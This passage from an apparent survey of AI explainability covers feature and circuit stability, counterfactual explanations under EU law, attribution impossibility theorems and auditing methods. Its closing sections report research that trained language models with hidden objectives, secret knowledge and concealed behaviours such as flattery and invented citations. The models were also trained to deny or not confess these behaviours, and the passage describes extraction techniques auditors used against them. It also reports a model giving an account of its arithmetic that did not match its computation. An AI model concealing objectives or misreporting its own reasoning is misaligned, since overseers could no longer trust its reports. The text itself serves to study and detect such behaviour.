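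Checking whether features reappear also helps show whether they reflect what a model has learned. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automated descriptions of the features could still score well.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference version trained on 500 million tokens. With a variant of TopK, 2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. The reconstructions were nearly as good as the reference's long before most of the features matched. In one loosely matched pair, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical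 topics, while its counterpart in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code. They also prove that more data is sure to make the features converge only if there is a single best set of features and training finds it.

Many researchers download one trained autoencoder and use it for every input. This makes their results repeatable, but it has the same drawback as fixing LIME's random seed.

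### Circuits

A circuit depends on the prompts that researchers use to find it. They score each connection in the network by its effect on the output, average the scores over a set of prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much the resulting circuits vary in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. When they redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset 100 times, the average overlap was 0.56. At that level, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14.

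Some of this variation is real. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With a faster gradient-based estimate, it often exceeded the average, so the estimate added noise. The method's settings also mattered. On a task where Llama has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, changing two settings of one method reduced the overlap to 0.09.

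Some researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 when they redraw the prompts. They also note that their measure treats all connections equally, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by connections that change. Low overlap could mean that several circuits fit the same behaviour, but it doesn't prove this.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the noise with a better way of scoring connections. The standard method moves the input gradually from one prompt to another and multiplies a connection's total change in activation by its average gradient. Their method multiplies each small change in activation by the gradient at that step and adds up the products. For example, suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first tenth of the path and from 1 to 2 in the rest, and the output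 rises only by the amount above 1, for a total of 1. The standard method gives the connection a score of 1.8, and the new one gives it 1. In their tests, when they redrew the prompts, circuits from the new method overlapped at least as much as those from the standard one.

Better scoring doesn't remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues found circuits for 1,000 individual prompts that tested subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small using different templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Weight-sparse models have more compact circuits, but they showed no strong sign of solving this problem.

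Méloux and colleagues had found a much higher overlap, 0.80, when they paraphrased prompts. But they left subject-verb agreement out of that figure, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets rather than circuits for single prompts. If the network uses different connections for different wordings, a circuit that changes with the wording is correct, just as the local slopes of max(x₁, x₂) are correct when they reverse. A circuit averaged over all the wordings would be steadier but might not describe well how the network handles any of them.

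Guarantees are possible for circuits too. *Certified Circuits* (2026) combines results from randomly reduced versions of a dataset and abstains on any part of the circuit it can't settle. The resulting circuit provably stays the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset, but the guarantee doesn't cover small changes to a single input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that such changes can stop a circuit from matching the model's behaviour, and that most methods for finding circuits offer no guarantee against this.

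### Explanations from the weights alone

Premise 4 is strongest when it concerns only the weights, because changing the input doesn't change them. An explanation that uses only the weights is the same for every input, so its local Lipschitz value is 0. For the example network, such an explanation might be "The network adds its two features and returns the amount by which the sum exceeds 1." This is true on both sides of the kink, and it also explains why the gradient jumps there.

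However, this explanation doesn't by itself account for any one prediction. To explain why the output was 0.02, someone has to add that the features were 0.5 and 0.52. The explanation then depends on the input again, and at (0.5, 0.49) it becomes "the sum was 0.01 too small". Similarly, a bank's formula is the same for every applicant, but someone the bank has refused needs to know which of their own figures kept the result below the threshold.

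For a network this small, applying the rule to a case takes only a little arithmetic. Nobody has a comparably simple rule for a large language model. Parameter decomposition and the search for circuits in weight-sparse models also rely on inputs. The weights between a transcoder's features apply to every prompt, but they can depend on the transcoder's training text or on the random seed, even though the model's own weights never change.

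## What inputs and outputs can and cannot show

Querying a model establishes facts about its outputs that no later discovery about its weights can overturn. In the example network, f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), changing the input from (1, 1) to (0, 1) lowers the output from 1 to 0. The same is true of its three-neuron equivalent and of any other program that returns the same outputs at these two points. This evidence covers only the changes someone has tried and the version of the model they tested, but it doesn't depend on any theory of how the model works.

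### What an affected person needs to know

Facts of this kind are often enough for a person rejected on the basis of a model's output. Wachter and colleagues write that such a person may want an explanation to help them understand the decision, contest it, and learn what would have to change for a better result next time. They argue that none of these aims requires knowing the model's internal logic, and that a counterfactual can help with all three.

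Wachter and her co-authors describe a loan applicant with a recorded income of £30,000 who would have succeeded with £45,000. If she actually earns £45,000, she can use this counterfactual to identify which record to dispute. Without it she might have to check tens of thousands of items, because they find nothing in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that obliges a company to say which records most influenced a decision. She can correct the figure without a technical explanation of the model, though she would need one to find out why the model came to rely on income.

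If her income really is £30,000, the counterfactual helps her decide whether to reapply after a pay rise. But the bank may have changed its model by then, so Wachter and colleagues suggest that companies could promise by contract to give the better result to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. She might also raise her income by changing careers, which the model might count against her.

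Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals may not be enough when people need to understand how a system functions, and that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for racial bias. They don't provide that evidence because each one looks at only one person. An auditor who can't see the model's weights can still compare groups by querying it about thousands of applicants.

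### The Court of Justice on automated credit scores

The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) contradicted the 2017 claim by Wachter and colleagues that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. Yet the information that Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The company also said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

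An Austrian court found in 2019 that this did not let CK understand how the company had arrived at its prediction. When the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce that decision, she went to a second Austrian court, which asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose. An expert appointed by the second court wanted CK to receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value.

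"Equal weighting" is a small model-driven explanation, and the person concerned can learn little from such a statement. The example network also weights its two features equally, but someone who knows only this can't tell whether changing either feature would change the output.

The Court of Justice ruled that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and of its result. It held that a company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Even if the system is complex, the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. The Court added that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the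 company to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

This comes close to endorsing counterfactuals, but the word "could" leaves the decision to the national court, and the ruling doesn't make a counterfactual sufficient in every case. The explanation also has to concern the scoring the company actually used, so a counterfactual calculated from a different scoring rule would not be enough, even if it were clear. If the assessment sent to the operator differed from the result sent to CK, the company has to explain the difference.

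The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. EU law therefore rules out an Austrian provision that denied access, as a general rule, whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

The Austrian court had worried that a company could give people false information. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied how well outsiders could detect this. In their setting, an auditor or a group of users collects many decisions with their explanations and checks whether these are consistent with one another. This can take impractically many queries, particularly when the model has many features. They conclude that a person who receives only a prediction and an explanation may be unable to verify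 that the company didn't make up the explanation.

Counterfactuals are easier to check in one respect, since a single query shows whether the altered input changes the decision. CK could not make that query. Wachter and colleagues propose that companies offer individuals or independent auditors an interface for requesting counterfactuals, and perhaps for computing them. The company would also have to keep a copy of the model it used for the decision, since a newer version might give a different answer.

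### Whether understanding requires the implementation

The philosopher Emily Sullivan makes a more general case for not looking inside a neural network in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She asks whether scientists can understand something in the world, such as a disease, through a network whose workings they don't understand.

Her simplest example is a program that calculates factorials, such as 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A recursive program turns 7! into 7 × 6!, then 6! into 6 × 5!, and so on, and doesn't start multiplying until it reaches the end. An iterative program keeps a running product from the start. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials doesn't have to know which program calculates them.

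Sullivan's next example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of people occupy squares on a board, and anyone with more than 70% of their neighbours from the other type moves to the nearest empty square. The board ends up segregated, although everyone would have been content in a local minority. Schelling used coins on a checkerboard, but a computer program written in any language gives the same insight. The model did not explain segregation in real cities until many years later, when researchers had evidence, which Sullivan calls limited, that people there move for such reasons. She calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that this, rather than the model being a closed box, is the main obstacle to understanding.

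She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

| What the network does | Evidence linking it to the phenomenon |
|---|---|
| Identifies melanoma in photographs of moles | Strong, since doctors already know how a mole's appearance relates to cancer |
| Predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records | Partial, since the network seems to rely in part on which tests doctors had ordered |
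| Predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Weak, since the network may respond to grooming and to conventions for profile pictures |

The first network helps doctors explain why a mole needs a biopsy. The third can't support a theory about hormones before birth, although the researchers who built it thought it could. Because the three are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that something other than opacity accounts for the difference.

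In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, Räz and Beisbart (2022) reply that even if link uncertainty matters, understanding the network may matter too. They think Sullivan's claim is tenable only for a weak notion of understanding, which makes it a weak claim, and they reject it if understanding a phenomenon means being able to explain it. Their logical point seems right, because comparing three equally opaque networks can't show what a less opaque one would add.

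Sullivan's own argument also requires some knowledge of the network. She wants researchers to check, for example with saliency maps, that a network separating dogs from wolves isn't responding to snow in the background. In later work, she still treats opacity as largely a problem of connecting the model to its target. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart has since tried to settle the matter by working out the conditions under which deep networks provide explanatory understanding.

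The argument about diseases and cities, whether or not it is right, doesn't carry over to explanations of the network itself. Sullivan accepts that understanding how a model works requires knowing its implementation, and that inputs and outputs alone offer very limited understanding unless the user already knows what the model computes. For example, someone who knows about factorials can easily make sense of a box that turns 5 into 120.

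### What a finite number of queries can miss

Even with factorials, the implementation can matter for inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose one program stores whole numbers of any size and another uses 64 bits for each number. They give the same answer for every factorial up to 20!, but 21! is too large for 64 bits, so the second program returns a wrong answer. Testing the numbers from 0 to 20 will show no difference between the programs, but a programmer can predict the error by reading the code.

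The odds are much worse if the exception could be anywhere. Suppose a network has 30 yes-or-no features and behaves normally on every combination except one. There are 2³⁰ combinations, or 1,073,741,824. If a tester submits a million at random, the probability of finding the exception is

1 − (1 − 1/2³⁰)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

or about 0.1%. An even chance would take about 744 million queries, and each extra bit in the pattern doubles that number. The same calculation applies to longer inputs if the unusual behaviour depends on 30 of their bits matching a pattern.

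A million queries that never trigger the behaviour still make it unlikely that it occurs on more than about three in a million inputs of the kind the tester sampled. But this limit applies only to random inputs. Someone who has planted the pattern, or has learned what it is, can submit it deliberately every time.

Researchers face this problem when they estimate how often a language model produces a rare output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The probability of the 30-bit pattern is slightly below that range. The paper treats plain random sampling as infeasible within the range. The alternative is to search for inputs that produce the output, then adjust the estimate to account for the search.

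In experiments from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), such searches worked better than extrapolating from the model's activations. But the paper describes a hypothetical model on which any search would fail. The model would return the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code. Someone who knows that the model computes this hash could still estimate the probability of any code, about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, by treating the codes as random.

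A model can also behave differently on the artificial inputs that explanation methods create than on real ones.

Even a complete table of a network's inputs and outputs would leave some questions open, such as whether the outputs came from the example network or from its functionally equivalent twin.

### The impossibility theorems

Regardless of the number of queries, attributions can fail because they condense a model's behaviour into one score per feature, which may leave out what the user wants to know. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines questions about how a model behaves close to one input, such as whether a higher credit score would raise an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

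Their theorems apply to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

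The difficulty arises even in networks with one feature. At x = 1 with a baseline of 0, a complete method must give x the score f(1) − f(0).

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of raising x slightly from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| min(1, 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| max(x, 2 − 3x) | 2 | 1 | −1 | Output rises |

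The score of 1 is compatible with all three effects. Conversely, x and max(x, 2 − 3x) are identical whenever x is above 0.5, but their scores have opposite signs. Every score in the table is correct as a comparison with the baseline, but the user can't tell from it whether to raise or lower x.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens at any input, for any feature, under two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Reasonably large networks of rectified linear units satisfy the second assumption. For any local behaviour and any score, the class then contains a model that has both. The attribution method's linearity extends the result to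 networks with many features, because such a network may depend on a single feature and ignore the rest.

So no rule for reading the scores can be reliable. Suppose a user wants to tell from the scores whether raising a feature makes the output rise or fall. If the output rises in one model and falls in another, but both have the same scores, any rule must return "falls" with the same probability, p, for both. It is then right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising one with probability 1 − p, so its average accuracy is 1/2, the same as tossing a coin.

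The theorems apply to integrated gradients even though it is a model-driven method with access to the weights. It averages behaviour near the input with behaviour far from it. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorems don't apply to it. For the four networks in the table, it is 1, 0, −1 and 1, which correctly predicts every effect. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, where the gradient exists, a user can always use it to determine whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. A user can estimate the gradient from queries, so the theorems aren't a reason to prefer either kind of explanation.

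The gradient becomes unreliable over larger distances. For min(3x, 2 − x) at x = 1, it suggests that lowering x will raise the output. This is true down to x = 0.5, where the output is 1.5, but at x = 0.2 the output is only 0.6. Wachter and colleagues give a more extreme case, where the goal is a score of −10 or less from a function of one variable. Extending the slope at the starting point gives an input of −2.5, but the score there is 91.5. The counterfactual correctly gives an input of 2.15.

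### How far the theorems reach

The theorems concern the worst case, since they require a rule to work for every model in the class. One objection is that training may rarely produce the models on which the rule fails. Bilodeau and colleagues responded by also studying average performance, starting with very simple models such as f(x) = ax² − x.

Suppose the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75. At x = 1, a complete method gives x a score of 0.25a − 1, while the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which is true of about 31% of the models if a comes from a standard normal distribution. For models of this general form, Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate between 25% and 50%.

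They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether the attributions predicted which way each feature moved the output and whether it moved it much.

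SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On some of the tables, the gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that samples close to the input did much better. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. The image results are weaker evidence against the methods than the table results, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people usually read a heatmap by region.

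Such mistakes can affect important decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values close to zero as showing that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measure of survival. Values close to zero don't establish this, because if a network has only one feature, x, a complete method gives x a score of 0 whenever the network's output is the same at the input and the baseline, however much it varies in between.

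An earlier theorem, which Bilodeau and colleagues credit to Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, shows a problem with requiring attributions to be stable. Attributions that change continuously with the input can fail as advice on how to change the input near a decision boundary, where the best direction of change may suddenly reverse.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that without a baseline, completeness conflicts with another standard requirement, sensitivity. For example, if a network returns 1 for every input, completeness requires the scores to add up to 1, even though no feature has any effect. The paper also proves that a complete method can't satisfy a local version of sensitivity. In the table above, min(1, 2x) doesn't respond to small changes at x = 1, so a local rule would give x a score of 0, but completeness requires 1.

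*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a model-driven method that gives up completeness. The method scores the internal parts of language models only to compare them with one another. Adding 5 to every score would change nothing, so the sum of the scores can't represent a difference in output. The method isn't linear either, since a part that it scores alone always gets 0. The theorems therefore don't apply, so their proof doesn't rule the method out, but that doesn't show that its scores answer the user's question.

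According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still tell the user nothing beyond the prediction. The paper's examples include gradients of functions whose outputs change only in steps. The gradient of a decision tree, for instance, is 0 almost everywhere, whichever features the tree uses.

*The Attribution Impossibility*, the result about correlated features and retrained models, has a much simpler proof, verified by the proof checker Lean. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no single ranking can be faithful to both. A user can avoid this problem by explaining only one fixed model, but the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues would still apply.

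### Asking the question directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the question precisely and then answer it with queries. Suppose a user wants to know whether any change to a feature within a distance δ changes the output by at least ε. If the output can't change faster than L times as fast as the feature, it can't rise by ε and return within too narrow a range, so random queries will eventually find any such change. With n queries, the probability of detecting it is

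1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never reports an effect where there is none. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect the effect of one feature with a probability of 92%.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries give a probability above 90%. At that rate of growth, 20 features would take roughly 200 million.

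The guarantee also depends on L, which someone with only query access may not know. It doesn't help with the 30-bit pattern, because changing a single bit can switch the output completely, and even queries that differ from the pattern by one bit don't reveal it.

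## What weights and neurons can and cannot show

Some facts about a network are easy to read from its weights but almost impossible to establish by querying it. Suppose both features in the example network, f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), are between 0 and 1. The formula shows that the output never exceeds 1, because x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most 1. Someone with only query access could try a million inputs and still not be certain of this.

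The weights help most when a behaviour is rare. For example, a neuron can respond to only one pattern of 30 bits, with k ones, if it has a weight of 1 for each bit that must be 1, a weight of −1 for each bit that must be 0, and a bias of −(k − 1). Its activation is then 1 for the exact pattern and 0 for everything else. Anyone who looks at the neuron's 30 weights can read off the pattern, which random queries would be very unlikely to find.

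Reading the weights doesn't always work. If the network calculated the SHA-256 hash of its input and compared it with a stored code, a reader would discover that the network has a trigger but couldn't work out what the trigger is. In a large language model, the reader would also have to find the right 30 weights among billions.

### Explaining a system by its working parts

To philosophers of science, a mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities produce something, as the chambers and valves of a heart pump blood. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should explain neural networks as mechanisms. They accept that LIME shows which features mattered for one prediction and that a counterfactual shows what would have changed one decision, but argue that no number of such answers explains how the system works as a whole. They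 think people need that explanation to anticipate what the system will do in new situations. They recommend studying a network as biologists study an organism, because training, rather than a programmer, gives the network's parts their roles.

Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes the work as decomposition, localisation and recomposition. In the example network, a researcher would decompose the "and" function into adding the features, then comparing the sum with a threshold. They would localise both operations in the hidden neuron. For recomposition, they would build a new network from this description and check that it behaves like the original.

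Both papers use the example of InceptionV1, a real network that classifies images. Chris Olah and his colleagues found neurons in it that seemed to detect curves. They traced the connections back to the input and found that earlier neurons detect short edges, which later layers combine into lines and then curves. To check that the neurons weren't just recognising particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. They then set the weights of an empty network by hand to follow their description, and it responded to the same images much as the original did. The hand-built network could easily have failed, so its success supports their description better than a plausible interpretation of a heatmap would.

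Kästner and Crook base their argument for safety on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when a paper label with the word "phone" was stuck on it. A heatmap would highlight the label without explaining why CLIP relied on it. The researchers also found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and predicts others like it. Kästner and Crook say ordinary testing could not have foreseen the problem, but anyone who thought of sticking a label on an apple could have found it with one query. The neurons were therefore mainly useful for suggesting what to test.

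One objection is that a model with 175 billion parameters is too complex to explain this way. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers look for patterns that recur across many parameters, and that an abstract description is often enough. Another objection is that biologists still don't understand the brain. They answer that a network is easier to study, because researchers know every weight and can run any experiment on it. They concede that the work is expensive and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They regard other explanation methods as complementary.

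Rabiza is more cautious. In some complex systems, each part's behaviour depends so heavily on the others that studying the parts separately reveals little. He suggests that researchers may have to settle for explaining small, local mechanisms, as neuroscientists often do, or study the overall pattern of connections instead. He also points out that a correct account of the parts may mean nothing to people without technical training.

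### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One of their prompts asked for the sum of 36 and 59. The graph showed two main routes to the answer, which ran in parallel:

- On one route, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums of roughly 92.
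- On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

Only 95 is close to 92 and ends in 5, so the two routes together gave the right answer. When the researchers asked the model how it got that answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but nothing in the graph corresponded to carrying a 1.

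Lindsey and colleagues think the difference comes from training. The model learned to describe arithmetic from explanations people had written, but it had to learn to do the arithmetic by itself, and nothing forced the two to match. The finding applies to sums the model answers immediately. A model that writes out its working before answering may use the written steps.

These two routes would be hard to discover by querying the model, since even a wrong answer might not reveal them. If the model returned 85, for example, it could have failed to carry the 1, or combined the right last digit with a poor estimate of the answer's size.

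The researchers also found the last-digit features active in texts with no explicit sum, such as a journal citation where the model had to work out the year from the volume number. Interventions confirmed that the features did the arithmetic there too. This is the kind of general knowledge that Kästner and Crook want, because it extends beyond the original prompt. But it relies on the graph being right, and the graph comes from a replacement model that may compute its outputs differently from the original model.

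### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Finding a circuit that reproduces a behaviour doesn't show that it is the only one. In the example network's three-neuron twin, h₂ and h₃ cancel each other out, so the circuit containing only h₁ and the circuit containing all three neurons both reproduce the behaviour perfectly.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the alternative circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit in the network separately, and 85 computed the function perfectly.

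They then tried to interpret each circuit by finding a logic gate for every neuron. A neuron's activations can fit more than one gate. For example, max(0, x₁ + x₂) is 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 2 for (1, 1). This neuron computes "or" if any activation above 0 counts as "on", but "and" if only activations above 1 count. Méloux and colleagues accepted an interpretation only if every neuron's gate was consistent with those of the neurons feeding into it. An average of 536 interpretations per circuit still passed, more than 45,000 in total.

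They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for "exclusive or" and searching for neurons that could be carrying them out. They tested each match by intervention, requiring that changing a step in the algorithm have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching their steps to neurons.

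The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can count the circuits in a language model this way, and Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to one. But they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why.

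These numbers probably overstate the disagreement, because many of the circuits may differ only in superfluous neurons, like the two circuits in the twin. But the two algorithms for "exclusive or" are different accounts of how the network works, and the evidence didn't support one over the other.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. If two accounts of a circuit both correctly predict the effect of changing a weight, an engineer can use either. This is reasonable for engineering, but it doesn't help with questions that have only one true answer, such as whether a model carried the 1 when adding two numbers.

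Another reply is to demand stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, so preferring the smallest circuit isn't enough. They suggest that an explanation should also justify leaving parts out. The circuit with only h₁ fails this test, because setting h₂ to 0 in the twin changes the output.

Disabling part of a large network to test whether that part matters can mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, mentions the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a model compensate for the disabled one. A part can therefore matter even if removing it has little effect.

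Circuits can also differ because the model uses different mechanisms for different inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different variants of one task could share few connections, and often failed to reproduce the model's behaviour on the other variants. The paper therefore groups examples that the model seems to process alike and finds a circuit for each group. This separates mechanisms that apply to different inputs, but it doesn't resolve cases where several explanations fit the same inputs equally well.

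### Random weights as a control

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reported that features from sparse autoencoders often score about as well on models with random weights as on trained ones. The scores aren't meaningless, however, because they fell to around chance in a further control. This control gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so a word no longer had a consistent representation.

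An autoencoder may find a feature for the word "serendipitous" even in a random network. A likely explanation is that the autoencoder is finding structure in the text itself. Most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network may pass this pattern on through its layers. The feature is then real, but it comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

The gap between trained and random networks also varies. An earlier study of single-layer transformers and a study of chess-playing models both found that the scores did separate the two. Among the language models in the newer tests, the gap was wider for small models than for large ones. The researchers recommend running a random network alongside the trained one as a routine control, much as a drug trial uses a placebo, and measuring how abstract the features are as well as how easy they are to describe. They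 don't conclude that the features of trained models are worthless.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on an easier version of their artificial data, in which all 3,200 known features were equally common. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features. A BatchTopK autoencoder recovered only three, yet it still accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the activations. Sparse autoencoders can therefore find nearly all the true features, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that they have, and for a real language model nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

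Interventions alone don't solve this problem either, since the partly random autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones in the editing test. A convincing result needs to show both that changing the feature changes the output as the explanation predicts and that features from a random control do noticeably worse.

### How much remains unexplained

Published examples of internal explanations are mostly successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, a graph covers only part of the computation, and understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took them hours.

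The curve detectors in InceptionV1 involve about 50,000 parameters in the first five layers. Rabiza says the whole network has 22 layers and between five and six million parameters, so the very thorough study of these detectors covered roughly 1% of the network's parameters. He also compares the one-layer transformer in Anthropic's early work on sparse autoencoders with GPT-3, which has 96 layers.

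Methods have since reached much larger models, but with considerable losses, as with the autoencoder for GPT-4. Long outputs are also difficult to explain. According to Barez and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one particular token. An AI agent may write thousands of tokens during a task, and researchers don't yet have a good way to summarise the computation behind a plan that develops across them.

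Understanding a mechanism also doesn't guarantee control over it. Barez and colleagues note that an intervention that changes one model's behaviour on one task may fail on another task or another model.

### Audits with and without access to the internals

The most direct way to compare the two kinds of access is to hide something in a model and see who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had neither, failed.

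This result doesn't show that the winning teams succeeded because they had the weights. The training data contained documents that described the errors, so a team could learn a lot by searching them. The winning teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also questioned the model and analysed the data. To measure the value of the weights, the researchers would have needed one team with the weights but not the data, and another with the data but not the weights.

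In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues separated the two kinds of access more cleanly. They trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying having it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and a third knew the user's gender. A smaller language model, the auditor, had to guess the secret. It saw the trained model's answer to a prompt and, in some tests, extra evidence from either the activations or further queries.

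On ordinary prompts, the auditor did better in most settings when it also saw words that the researchers had decoded from a middle layer's activations. As a control, they decoded words in the same way from the original model, which had never learned the secret. Those words didn't help, except with the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decipher.

Querying did better when the prompts asked for the secret directly. The best techniques involved writing the start of a message and letting the model continue it. With these, the auditor identified the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The secret word was harder to extract with every method. Activations were less useful on these prompts partly because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations.

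In an earlier draft, internal methods looked much more effective on the secret word. The researchers had trained those models on so little unrelated text that the secret biased their activations. When they added ordinary conversations to the training data, this advantage disappeared. Other experiments with planted secrets could have the same flaw, which would favour internal methods.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger comparison. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for one country's interests. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it, for a total of 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses. These are some of the success rates:

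| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Queries | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | Queries | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's part | Queries | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings for the model's own answers | Queries | 51.6% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

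In the three best results, a second language model wrote the varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. So the large gains came from the variety of the prompts, not from query access itself.

Whether internal tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped in one case where the model was biased against AI regulation, by revealing features related to the subject. The investigator found the bias in 8 of 16 attempts with sparse autoencoders, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone and 15 of 16 with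 each of two querying tools.

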